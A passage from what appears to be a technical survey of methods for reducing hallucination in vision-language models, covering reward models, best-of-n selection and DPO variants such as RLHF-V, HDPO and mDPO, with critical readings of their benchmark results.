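The hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench's 96 questions suggest the opposite. The smaller model's rate fell from 76% to 67% with the better data and was 68% after reinforcement learning. The larger model's rate fell from 84% to 55%, then rose to 57%. Each question accounts for about one percentage point, so reinforcement learning made no measurable difference to the share of answers containing a hallucination. The drop from 84% also overstates the benefit of the new data, because the researchers had chosen questions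 that made the larger model hallucinate.

MMHal-Bench also has an overall score from GPT-4, which takes account of how informative an answer is. That score did rise with reinforcement learning, from 1.76 to 2.05 for the smaller model and from 2.43 to 2.53 for the larger one. Since the hallucination rate didn't fall, the answers had probably become more informative. The ablations, which add one component at a time to the smaller model, give more detail:

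| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 81.0 | 1.3 | 76.0 |
| Original LLaVA, then RLHF with a 7B reward model | 85.4 | 1.4 | 78.2 |
| Better supervised data | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Better data, then RLHF with a 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Better data, then RLHF with a 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Better data, then Fact-RLHF with a 13B reward model | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

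The larger reward model accounted for most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench but did not change the MMHal-Bench score. Only Fact-RLHF raised that score. However, a difference of 0.3 is weak evidence, because the ablations don't separate the effect of the captions from that of the rules about length and correct answers, and a different table in the paper gives the original LLaVA 1.55 instead of 1.3.

The gain on LLaVA-Bench was also uneven. Scores for complex reasoning rose from 95.0 to 109.5, while those for conversation and detailed description rose by about four points each. The reward favoured longer answers for complex reasoning, and Sun and colleagues note that automated judges may score long answers higher. On POPE, the model answered "yes" to 41.8% of the questions after reinforcement learning, down from 47.1%, although "yes" is correct for half of them.

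Two of the paper's examples show that the effect was mixed. When asked about the gender of a person riding a motorcycle, the earlier models answered "woman" and "man", though nobody was riding it. The model trained with reinforcement learning replied that it could see only a parked motorcycle. When asked where another photograph was taken, the same model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and claimed that a sign gave the airport's name. The paper presents this answer as more helpful, but the reference answer mentions only a sign welcoming people to Houston. The city has two large airports, so the name looks like a guess.

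A later comparison gives a more favourable picture, though still a mixed one. Yu and colleagues, who developed the rival method RLHF-V, tested the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF against LLaVA:

| Measure | LLaVA | LLaVA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a false object (Object HalBench) | 63.0% | 38.1% |
| Answers with any error, marked by people | 80.8% | 72.6% |
| Answers with an object error, marked by people | 46.6% | 37.7% |
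| Answers with a position error, marked by people | 21.2% | 17.8% |
| Answers with a number error, marked by people | 19.9% | 18.5% |

The automatic count of false objects fell by about 40%, but the share of answers in which people found any kind of error fell by only about 10%, or about 12 answers on the 146 prompts they marked. Counting errors hardly changed. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the better supervised data, so neither figure measures the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

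Yu and colleagues also found that LLaVA-RLHF still relied on which objects usually occur together. For the ten objects most common in kitchens, its hallucination rate was 13.1% across all images and 17.4% in pictures of kitchens. For the ten most common in living rooms, the rate was 23.7% across all images and 34.5% in pictures of living rooms.

### Marking the false words

A comparison between two long answers doesn't show the reward model which words were wrong. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, collected more precise feedback in a dataset called M-HalDetect. They had InstructBLIP, another open model, describe each of 4,000 COCO images four times. Ten annotators then divided the 16,000 descriptions into accurate segments, inaccurate segments and "analysis", meaning subjective remarks, such as a comment on a street's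 lively atmosphere.

The researchers used these labels to train reward models that classify text as accurate or not. The sentence-level model was right 79.2% of the time. The segment-level model reached 83.9%, but it needed an annotator to mark where each segment began and ended, so it couldn't be used to score new answers.

The two-class version also had a loophole. It counted analysis as accurate and gave it very high scores, so a description could score well by speculating about the mood of the kitchen instead of saying what was in it. The researchers therefore used a version that treats analysis as a third class. Its accuracy was lower, at 71.4%, but only because it had one more distinction to make. When they merged the accurate and analysis classes, it performed about as well as the two-class version.

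This reward model was used for best-of-n selection rather than reinforcement learning. The vision-language model writes n answers to the same question, and the reward model estimates the probability p that each sentence contains no hallucination. An answer's score is the average of −log p over its sentences, and the answer with the lowest score is selected. Three sentences with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of 0.30. Adding a bland fourth sentence with a probability of 0.9 improves the score to 0.25, even though the doubtful sentence is still there.

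People then marked the selected descriptions of 50 new images. Excluding analysis, 29% of the words in InstructBLIP's ordinary descriptions were inaccurate. Choosing the best of 16 samples reduced this to 18%, and choosing the best of 64 reduced it to 13%, the 55% reduction that Gunjal and colleagues report. Choosing the worst of 64 raised it to 47%. InstructBLIP could evidently produce much better and much worse descriptions of the same image, and the reward model's scores distinguished many of them.

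The same reward model helped LLaVA much less than InstructBLIP. Choosing the best of 16 samples reduced LLaVA's rate of inaccurate words by 15%, from 19.5% to 16.6%, compared with a 38% reduction for InstructBLIP, also with 16 samples. LLaVA began with fewer errors, and the reward model had learned from InstructBLIP's mistakes, which may have differed from LLaVA's. With 50 images, a change of three percentage points could also be due to chance. A third model, mPLUG-Owl, began with far more errors and improved more. The paper reports a 57% reduction for mPLUG-Owl, but the rates in the results table, 52.4% before and 29.3% after, imply 44%.

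Best-of-64 selection takes 64 generations for every answer, which Gunjal and colleagues call prohibitively slow for real use. They also trained InstructBLIP directly on the marked segments, with a variant of DPO that needs no pairs:

L = −E[log σ(β · k)], where k = r for an accurate segment and −r for an inaccurate one

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the segment's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, both conditioned on the image, the question and the preceding text. Minimising the loss makes accurate segments more probable and inaccurate ones less probable. If an image shows a red kettle but no microwave, training on "A red kettle stands beside a microwave" would raise the probability of the segment mentioning the kettle and lower that of the segment mentioning the microwave, whereas a single score for the sentence would treat both alike.

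This training reduced the share of inaccurate words from 29% to 17%, almost as much as choosing the best of 64 samples, without having to generate the extra samples. When the researchers also discouraged the analysis segments instead of ignoring them, the benefit disappeared and 30% of the words were inaccurate. They suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a subjective remark, so a model that avoids such remarks keeps describing after it has covered what is visible in the image.

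The researchers didn't measure coverage, and they noticed that the descriptions had become slightly more generic. Some of the reduction may therefore come from including fewer details that could be wrong.

### Newer reward models

By 2025, researchers were building reward models on much stronger vision-language models and comparing them on shared tests. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs of answers, 749 of them about hallucination. The reward model or judge picks the better answer in each pair, so guessing would be right half the time.

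To make the test hard, the researchers kept only the hallucination pairs that four small models had all judged wrongly. One of the four, Qwen2-VL-7B, therefore scored 19.1%, far below chance. GPT-4o scored 67.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 72.5%, but Gemini models exceeded 95% on randomly chosen pairs. The scores on the hard pairs shouldn't be read as a judge's accuracy in everyday use.

Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at perception, since the judges had higher error rates on questions about what is in the image than on reasoning questions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they used small models to filter the perception questions for difficulty but did not filter the reasoning questions that way.

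Newer reward models fall into three broad types, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared in *BaseReward* using the same training data. The simplest type gives a single number, as LLaVA-RLHF's did, and was right on 78.4% of the hallucination pairs. The second type writes a critique first and then scores it, and was right on only 66.1%, probably because the critiques were poor. The third type writes out which answer is better. R1-Reward, a model of this type that was trained with reinforcement learning and reasons at length before choosing, reached 85.7%. Zhang and colleagues still preferred the single-number type for training, because a policy needs a great many scores and long reasoning adds computation to each one.

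Readers can't tell from a single number whether an answer lost points for a wrong count or for clumsy prose. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the score easier to interpret while keeping the speed of a single-number model. Their reward model, VL-MDR, has 21 dimensions, including object counting and object location. It selects the three most relevant to the question, scores the answer on each and computes a weighted sum. It was right on 75.2% of the hallucination pairs, while the model it was built from scored 21.8% before this training. Skywork-VL-Reward, an ordinary single-number model, scored higher, at 79.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as a judge without special training, scored 70.7%. The commercial judges in these comparisons date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well be better.

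Some of the high scores may arise because the models were trained on data similar to the benchmark's. The hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench come from three earlier datasets, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. Zhang and colleagues trained on RLHF-V, and Chen and colleagues on both RLHF-V and RLAIF-V. Accuracy can be much lower on unfamiliar data. The hallucination reward model in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) chose correctly on 82.1% of held-out pairs from its own data but on only 67.7% of pairs from another dataset. That dataset covers general quality as well as hallucination, which probably explains part of the gap.

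### Does a better judge make a better reward?

Li, Wei and colleagues found that, at least for exam questions, judges that scored higher on VL-RewardBench also improved answers more. Each of six judges chose the best of eight answers to questions from MMMU-Pro, and the correlation between benchmark score and improvement was above 0.9.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found no such relationship when they tested their own reward models on captions as well as questions. They froze a vision-language model and trained only a very small set of weights, 2,048 in the smallest case, to turn its internal features into a score. For training data, they took captions from the web and changed a detail, so that "two brown horses beside a red fence" became "two brown horses beside a blue fence". They treated the original caption as the better one, so nobody had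 to label the pairs. With a 32-billion-parameter base model, the reward model was right on 81.0% of the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench.

The choice of edits made a large difference. Two such reward models, trained on different parts of the same data, had almost identical accuracy on a general test (59.7% and 60.3%), but on the hallucination pairs one scored 72.0% and the other 78.4%. In another experiment, the researchers used human captions as the good examples and the policy's own captions as the bad ones. The two sets of captions differ in style and length as well as in truth, and the resulting reward model consistently picked captions with more hallucinations.

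When the reward models trained on edited captions had to choose the best of 16 new captions, they did no better than the policy's default caption. Better captions were available, because a perfect selector would have reduced the share with a false object to 6–9%. The researchers then trained a new version on the policy's own outputs, which a program labeled right or wrong. This version reduced the share of captions with a false object by 5.1 percentage points, but its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, lower than the 66.9% and 68.2% of two earlier versions. The researchers used CHAIR both to label the outputs and to measure the result, so the improvement may not extend beyond COCO objects.

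Choosing among finished captions is also easier than changing the policy. Li, Fan and colleagues gave the policy one round of DPO on pairs of its own captions. When a reward model trained on edited captions picked the pairs, the share of captions with a false object fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. It fell to 41.4% when a reward model trained on the policy's own errors picked them, and to 41.2% when they were picked at random. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the reward model's choices caused the improvement.

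## Training on pairs of correct and hallucinated answers

LLaVA-RLHF needed a reward model, a value model and a constant supply of new answers to make the policy more likely to produce one kind of answer than another. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It has become a common choice for reducing hallucination because it takes less compute and is simpler to run, but developers still have to find a source of good pairs.

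### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective as LLaVA-RLHF, which is the average reward minus β times the policy's drift from the reference model. For any reward r, the policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

π*(y | I, x) = π₀(y | I, x) · exp(r(I, x, y) / β) / Z(I, x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to write two answers. If one answer has a reward 0.23 higher, the best policy is ten times as likely to write it as the other. The formula is hard to use directly because calculating Z requires a sum over every possible answer.

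Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(I, x, y) = β log [π*(y | I, x) / π₀(y | I, x)] + β log Z(I, x)

The loss for training a reward model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers. Both answers in a pair have the same image and question, so they have the same Z, and it cancels. Putting the rearranged reward into that loss gives the DPO loss:

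L = −E[log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | I, x) / π₀(y⁺ | I, x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | I, x) / π₀(y⁻ | I, x)])]

Computing this loss requires only two models, the policy and its frozen copy, both of which the developer already has. Training is therefore much like supervised fine-tuning, with no separate reward model and no need to sample answers during training.

DPO's derivation assumes that people's choices follow the same logistic formula as in reward-model training. The standard procedure also takes both answers in each pair from the reference model. If developers use someone else's pairs, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers, which brings the reference model closer to the one that produced them. In their experiments on text-only models with up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, but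 none of those tasks involved describing an image.

### A worked update

Suppose the good answer about the kitchen photograph is "A red kettle sits on the stove", the bad answer is "A red kettle sits next to a microwave", and β is 0.1. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69.

After some training, the policy's log-probability for the good answer is 2 higher than the reference model's, and its log-probability for the bad answer is 3 lower. The policy is therefore about seven times as likely as the reference model to write the good answer and about one twentieth as likely to write the bad one.

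- Margin = 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5
- Loss = −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.62 = 0.47

The next update raises the log-probability of the good answer and lowers that of the bad one. Its strength is proportional to σ(−margin), which has fallen from 0.50 at the start to 0.38. If the policy had ranked the pair the wrong way round by the same amount, it would be 0.62. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

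The loss depends only on the margin, so it can decrease even when the policy becomes less likely to write the good answer. If the log-probability of the good answer had fallen by 1 and that of the bad answer by 6, the margin would still be 0.5. The probability lost by both answers would have gone to other answers, which might contain different hallucinations.

DPO also uses no information about why one answer is better. If the good answers in a dataset are usually shorter, or come from a model with a different writing style, the policy can reduce the loss by copying the length or the style. Much of the work on pair construction is meant to prevent this.

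### Rewriting only the false words

One way to prevent it is to make the two answers nearly identical, as Yu and colleagues did in December 2023 with RLHF-V. They had found that annotators struggled to choose between long answers, because one might have the right number of chairs but the wrong colour for the kettle, while the other had the reverse. Even the answer they preferred could contain errors.

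They therefore collected about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, and asked annotators to rewrite only the false segments. If an answer wrongly said that the cat was lying on the table, the annotator would change "on" to "under". The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Each original answer and its correction formed a pair.

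Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and counts each token once. Yu and colleagues gave the corrected tokens more weight:

score = (sum over unchanged tokens + γ · sum over corrected tokens) / (U + γC)

The sums are of log-probabilities, U and C are the numbers of unchanged and corrected tokens, and γ is the extra weight, set to 5. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and four corrected ones, the corrected tokens would normally have 4/64 of the weight, or about 6%. With γ at 5, they have 20/80, or 25%. The division keeps long answers from scoring differently just because they have more tokens.

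The extra weight made little measurable difference. When the researchers trained with ordinary DPO instead, people found errors in 57.5% of the answers, compared with 55.5% with the extra weight, a difference of three answers out of 146. Errors about position became more common and errors about number less common. One probable reason for the small difference is that much of the unchanged text already has no effect on the margin DPO computes. Words before the first correction are the same in both answers and follow the same context, so their probabilities cancel.

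### Three different sizes of improvement

RLHF-V made Muffin hallucinate less on every measure, but by very different amounts:

| Measure | Muffin | RLHF-V | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a false object (Object HalBench) | 50.5% | 12.2% | 76% |
| Answers with an object error, marked by people | 33.6% | 21.9% | 35% |
| Answers with any error, marked by people | 74.7% | 55.5% | 26% |

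The paper's abstract advertises a reduction of 34.8% in "the hallucination rate", which is the middle row and covers objects only.

The reduction is largest on Object HalBench, partly because the benchmark contains only long descriptions, where Muffin invented many objects, and partly because it counts only COCO objects. The human annotators could mark any object, and many of their prompts were short questions. The last row is the hardest to improve because an answer must be free of every kind of error. At least a third of RLHF-V's answers contained an error but no object error.

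The model doesn't seem to have achieved this just by saying less. GPT-4 rated its answers on MMHal-Bench as more informative than before, with the score rising from 33.4 to 40.0. However, the model's score for detailed description on LLaVA-Bench fell from 79.7 to 75.3, and neither score measures coverage directly.

### What the corrections contributed

Yu and colleagues made two other changes at the same time. They fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large dataset of short questions about images and human-written answers, and they stopped cropping the training images at random. Developers crop images to make the training data more varied, but a crop can remove the cat from the kitchen photograph while the caption still mentions the cat, which teaches the model to describe things it can't see.

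Their ablations make it possible to separate these effects, at least roughly. The figures are the percentages of answers in which people found each kind of error:

| Training | Any error | Object | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| VQAv2 training only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| RLHF-V with cropping | 59.6 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| RLHF-V | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

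Training on VQAv2 alone, without preference pairs, accounts for half of the overall improvement. It reduced errors about number, possibly because VQAv2 has many counting questions, but had no effect on errors about objects or positions. The human corrections seem to be responsible for the improvement in those two. So the advertised 34.8% measures the effect of preference training fairly well, but the overall reduction doesn't.

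The evidence on cropping is weaker. Removing it reduced position errors from 13.7% to 7.5%, as expected, but object errors were slightly more common without it. Each answer counts for 0.7 percentage points, so these differences are nine and five answers, respectively. Accuracy on VQAv2's own test rose from 77.1% to 80.0% without cropping. That test is much larger, so this is better evidence that cropping did some harm.

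Yu and colleagues also tested their corrections against the comparisons collected for LLaVA-RLHF. Training Muffin on 200 corrections gave about the same hallucination rate as training it on 2,200 of those comparisons. Besides being more precise, the corrections had the advantage of addressing Muffin's own mistakes, whereas the comparisons were of answers from LLaVA. When the researchers used the corrections to train LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms.

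Copying a stronger model didn't work as a substitute. When the researchers fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 long descriptions written by GPT-4V, the model mentioned about 1.8 times as many objects. The share of answers with an object error rose from 21.9% to 45.2%, and the share with any error went back up to 75.3%, slightly worse than Muffin. They suspect the model had learned to give as much detail as GPT-4V without being able to see as much.

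The corrections also reduced errors caused by objects that often appear together, though perhaps not as much as the paper suggests. For the ten objects most common in kitchens, RLHF-V's hallucination rate was 3.8% across all images and 5.9% in pictures of kitchens. That gap of 2.1 percentage points is about half of LLaVA-RLHF's. But RLHF-V hallucinated much less in general, and its rate in kitchens was still about one and a half times its rate across all images, a larger ratio than LLaVA-RLHF's.

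### Matching the style of the two answers

In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced HA-DPO, which uses corrections from GPT-4 because human corrections are expensive. The model they wanted to improve described images from Visual Genome, a dataset with annotations for an average of 21 objects, 18 attributes and 18 relationships per image. GPT-4 received each description with all the image's annotations, identified false sentences and wrote a corrected version.

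At this point the correct answers contained GPT-4's phrasing and the hallucinated ones did not. When the researchers trained the model on these pairs, it learned the difference in style. Its sentences became less and less fluent, and eventually it repeated the same word or sentence and could no longer answer questions. To fix this, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite both answers in each pair without changing whether they were correct. The model stayed fluent when trained on the rewritten pairs. The final dataset had about 16,000 pairs from 2,000 images, including some that GPT-4 had turned into questions and answers.

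LLaVA-1.5-7B improved only slightly. GPT-4 judged 36.7% of the sentences in its descriptions false before training and 34.0% after. Rewriting both answers removes the difference in style between them, but the model then never trains on its own wording, which may limit what it learns about its own errors.

The paper's headline result is for MiniGPT-4, an early open model, whose accuracy on the random version of POPE rose by 35 percentage points, from 51.1% to 86.1%. The original model had answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions, so most of the gain came from training it to sometimes answer "no". The share of false sentences in its descriptions fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had no such bias toward "yes", gained less than one point on the same POPE questions.

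### Ranking answers by counting objects

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, from August 2025, uses the CHAIR formula to choose the better answer without people or GPT-4, a method it calls CHAIR-DPO. The model being trained writes two answers to the same prompt. An object detector, a separate network that finds and names the objects in an image, lists what is there. A program then computes each answer's CHAIRi score against that list, and the answer with the lower score becomes the preferred one.

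The program discards a pair if its two scores are equal. This removed nearly 90% of the data and left 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Discarding ties improved most hallucination scores, presumably because the model no longer had to learn from arbitrary choices.

With β = 0.2, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that contained a false object fell from 47.4% to 8.6% on Object HalBench. On AMBER it fell from 35.0% to 14.7%, while coverage fell from 51.7% to 46.6%. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. With β = 0.5, the share on AMBER was 18.4% and coverage was 48.7%, so developers can raise β to keep more coverage in exchange for more hallucination.

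The loss of coverage is not surprising, since a description that mentions only the cat ranks above a much fuller one with a single mistake. CHAIR-DPO also can't train a model to get the colour of the kettle or the position of the cat right, because descriptions that differ only in those details get the same score. The paper's three hallucination tests count only objects too. But AMBER uses human labels, so the model didn't merely learn to reproduce the detector's mistakes.

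### Provoking particular kinds of error

Waiting for a model to make mistakes may not produce enough of the kinds that matter. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to provoke them. The good answers in their method, HDPO, were existing high-quality descriptions, most of them by GPT-4V. They produced the bad answers with LLaVA in three ways:

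- **Distracted vision:** As the model writes, the researchers remove the visual tokens that receive the most attention and keep the 500 that receive the least. The model has to describe the kitchen from the parts of the image it would normally neglect.
- **Long answers:** They delete the last two sentences of a long, accurate description and have the model continue, with a phrase that encourages more detail. They repeat the continuation three times, and the later part drifts away from the image.
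- **Conflicting text:** GPT-4o-mini rewrites the accurate description so that it contradicts the image, and the researchers place this false text before the question. The model's misled answer becomes the bad one. The false text stays in the prompt during training, so the model learns to trust the image instead.

Training with HDPO on about 22,000 pairs reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions with a false object from 35.1% to 15.8%, while coverage of real objects fell only from 51.8% to 50.2%. The researchers then asked for answers of 800 words, which should make hallucination worse. The rate rose to 45.1% for the original model and 21.4% for the trained one, with almost identical coverage. This is some of the better evidence that preference training can remove false objects without removing real ones.

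It is less clear which type of pair reduced hallucination. With only the conflicting-text pairs, 51.2% of captions on a COCO test contained a false object, almost the same as the original model's 51.4%. Adding the long-answer pairs reduced the share to 28.4%, and then adding the distracted-vision pairs reduced it to 16.6%. But each addition also enlarged the dataset, from 6,000 pairs to 12,000 and then 22,000, and Fu and colleagues found that more data helped even when the mixture stayed the same. The conflicting-text pairs did help when the prompt contained false information. On a test of such prompts, the full method reduced the share of descriptions with a false object from 85.1% to 52.0%, though the researchers had built that test in the same way as the training data.

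GPT-4V's descriptions seem to help here, although copying them had made RLHF-V much worse. The base models differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the bad answers plausibly explain the difference. Supervised fine-tuning on a detailed description teaches the model to be detailed, while pairing that description with a bad one that is also detailed can teach it which details to leave out.

More pairs don't guarantee a better result. BPO, another method that Fu and colleagues tested, uses about 180,000 pairs. Some of its bad answers come from prompting the model with a weakened image, and others contain errors that a language model inserted. BPO raised coverage on AMBER to 58.8% but reduced the share of descriptions with a false object only to 33.5%. *DA-DPO* (2026) reuses the same pairs and attributes part of the problem to overfitting in ordinary DPO, which it tries to reduce by accounting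 for each pair's difficulty.

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, try to reduce the influence of language priors on the answers a model samples. Their method, ViPSy, first has the model write several captions for an image. An image generator then draws a new picture from each caption. A judge model lists the objects each new picture shares with the original, then combines the lists. If a caption mentions a microwave that isn't in the original, the new picture will probably show one, but the combined list shouldn't include it.

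The model then writes new answers with the list in its prompt, and the judge picks the most and least faithful as the pair. During DPO, the model gets only the image and the original question, so it has to learn to answer without the list. The judge has 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the model it helps train, so some of the benefit may come from the judge's better image recognition rather than from the drawings.

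### Results on the same base model

Researchers have tested all four of these methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B with AMBER's free descriptions, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| Method | Source of the pairs | Descriptions with a false object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4 corrects errors and rewrites both answers | 30.9% | 49.8% |
| CHAIR-DPO (β = 0.2) | Object count ranks two sampled answers | 14.7% | 46.6% |
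| HDPO | Accurate descriptions and provoked errors | 15.8% | 50.2% |
| ViPSy | Judge ranks answers written with a list of objects | 9.6% | Not given |

HDPO removes almost as many false objects as CHAIR-DPO and loses about a third as much coverage, so it is probably better for someone who wants full descriptions. ViPSy has the lowest hallucination rate, but Nam and Jeong leave AMBER's coverage score out of their main comparison, so the model could simply be mentioning fewer objects. ViPSy's scores on three general visual benchmarks rose, which is some evidence against that explanation.

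The rows come from different papers, so small differences between them mean little. For example, Nam and Jeong measured 36.8% for the untrained model, not 35.0%. Some disagreements are far larger. For POVID, which inserts errors into correct answers, Nam and Jeong report that 31.6% of Object HalBench descriptions contained a false object. The CHAIR-DPO paper reports 50.7%, which would mean that POVID hardly helped.

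### Training in stages on a larger model

A method that helps LLaVA-1.5-7B may do less for a stronger model. In *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift*, Xu (2026) worked at Meta with a model built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Xu first used supervised fine-tuning for basic skills such as recognising objects and reading text, then applied DPO with 50,000 to 120,000 harder pairs.

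Xu made each bad answer by changing a small detail in a good one, often a spatial relationship or a piece of text that was hard to read. In other pairs, the question had a false premise. One asks about a car in a picture of a garage with no car in it. The good answer points this out, and the bad answer describes a car. Long answers tend to contain more hallucinations, so Xu paired detailed good answers with equally detailed bad ones to keep the model from learning to prefer either length.

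The evaluation makes it hard to tell how much this training helped. Judge models compared answers from before and after it on about 839 varied cases. GPT-4o preferred the trained model in 32.9% of them and the earlier one in 24.7%, and most of the rest were ties. With two other judges, the gaps were 7.2 and 6.2 percentage points. The trained model seems better, but the judges considered how informative the answers were as well as their accuracy, and Xu reports no hallucination rate. In the paper's examples, the trained model declines to guess the number of pages in a closed book or the price of food with no price tag, and it is more cautious than GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash about identifying an unclear insect. Xu presents these as illustrations, not as a benchmark. The results also don't include a model trained on the same pairs in a single stage, so they can't show whether the order of training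 mattered.

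## Making preference training depend on the image

A model can reduce its DPO loss and still hallucinate almost as much as before. This can happen if the model learns which answers read better as text, without using the image. It can also happen if the model would almost never write the corrected answers in the training data. Training may make such an answer a thousand times more likely and still leave it too unlikely to appear.

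### Preference training without the pictures

In *MDPO* (June 2024), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether DPO needs images. They trained Bunny, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

The pairs came from Silkie, a dataset of answers by 12 models, so Bunny may have learned to recognise the better answer by its style.

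The test is less conclusive than it sounds, because DPO with images had so little effect that any other training with little effect would give similar results. DPO with images raised Bunny's score on MMHal-Bench, which has only 96 questions, from 2.11 to 2.28 out of six. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with a false object rose slightly, from 43.0% to 44.3%.

### The three terms of mDPO

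Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. All three terms use the reward that DPO derives from the policy and the reference model:

s(y, I) = β log [π(y | I, x) / π₀(y | I, x)]

I is the original image and I⁻ is a damaged version of it. The terms, which mDPO adds together with equal weight, are:

- **Answer term:** −log σ(s(y⁺, I) − s(y⁻, I))
- **Image term:** −log σ(s(y⁺, I) − s(y⁺, I⁻))
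- **Anchor term:** −log σ(s(y⁺, I) − δ)

The answer term is ordinary DPO. In the image term, the answer stays the same and only the image changes, so the model can't use wording to tell the two sides apart. Suppose the good answer is "A red kettle sits on the stove" and the damaged image shows only the chairs. If training has raised the log-probability of this answer by 2 for both images, the difference is zero and the loss is still 0.69, as it was at the start. If the log-probability has risen by 2 with the full image and fallen by 3 with the damaged one, the loss is 0.47 with β at 0.1.

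However, the image term's loss is also 0.47 if the log-probability hasn't changed with the full photograph and has fallen by 5 with the damaged one. The model has then only learned to react to damaged images, which users rarely supply.

DPO's loss allows the good answer's probability to fall, and the anchor discourages this but doesn't rule it out. Wang and colleagues set δ to zero, so the anchor compares the good answer's probability with its probability under the reference model. The anchor loss is 0.74 if the log-probability has fallen by 1 and 0.60 if it has risen by 2.

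The ablation on Bunny shows that the two additions work better together:

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench descriptions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three terms (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

On Object HalBench, the anchor alone lowers the hallucination rate by 4 percentage points, the image term alone by 10, and the two together by about 17. When experts compared answers from the two versions of Bunny on MMHal-Bench, they preferred the DPO version's answer in only 11% of cases.

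About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from questions with a false premise, such as asking for the brand of a microwave that isn't in the image. The score on these rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On questions about attributes, the score fell from 3.92 for the untrained model to 3.08 with mDPO. This fall may be due to chance, since there were only 12 questions of each type, but there is no sign that Bunny got better at recognising colours or materials.

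### Choosing the worse image

How well the image term works depends on the choice of damaged image. Wang and colleagues got their best result with a random crop of 0–20% of the original. They don't state clearly whether they keep or remove this part, but they describe the result as lacking visual information, which suggests that they keep it. Larger crops of 20–50% raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 27.0% to 33.7%. Using an unrelated photograph raised it to 40.7%, not much better than the 44.3% for DPO. An unrelated photograph is probably too easy to reject, since the model only has to detect that it shows a different scene.

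*RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the crop with a different but similar photograph. It takes a good answer from a stronger model and removes the words for objects, attributes and relations. It then searches the training set for a similar image and has the model fill in the gaps using that image. For the kitchen, the search might find another kitchen that has a microwave and a blue kettle. The completed text becomes the bad answer, and the second kitchen becomes the worse image in the image term. Both then differ from the originals in details that are plausible in a kitchen, which are the kind that language priors lead models to get wrong.

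The measured benefit is small. LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on data from 11,000 images, gained 0.5 points on the random version of POPE, 0.2 on the popular version and less than 0.1 on the adversarial one. The 13-billion-parameter model gained between 0.6 and 2.0 points. In an ablation on the smaller model, adding the image term to ordinary DPO changed the three POPE scores by 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1 points, which suggests that the term contributed little to them. The ablation also lists identical results on all five measures for image-term weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which looks like a copying error.

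Xing and colleagues also tested mDPO, which changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE scores by no more than 0.1 points and lowered its LLaVA-Bench score from 64.1 to 59.0. The POPE results suggest that mDPO's benefits don't extend to simple questions about which objects are present. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured descriptions and open questions.

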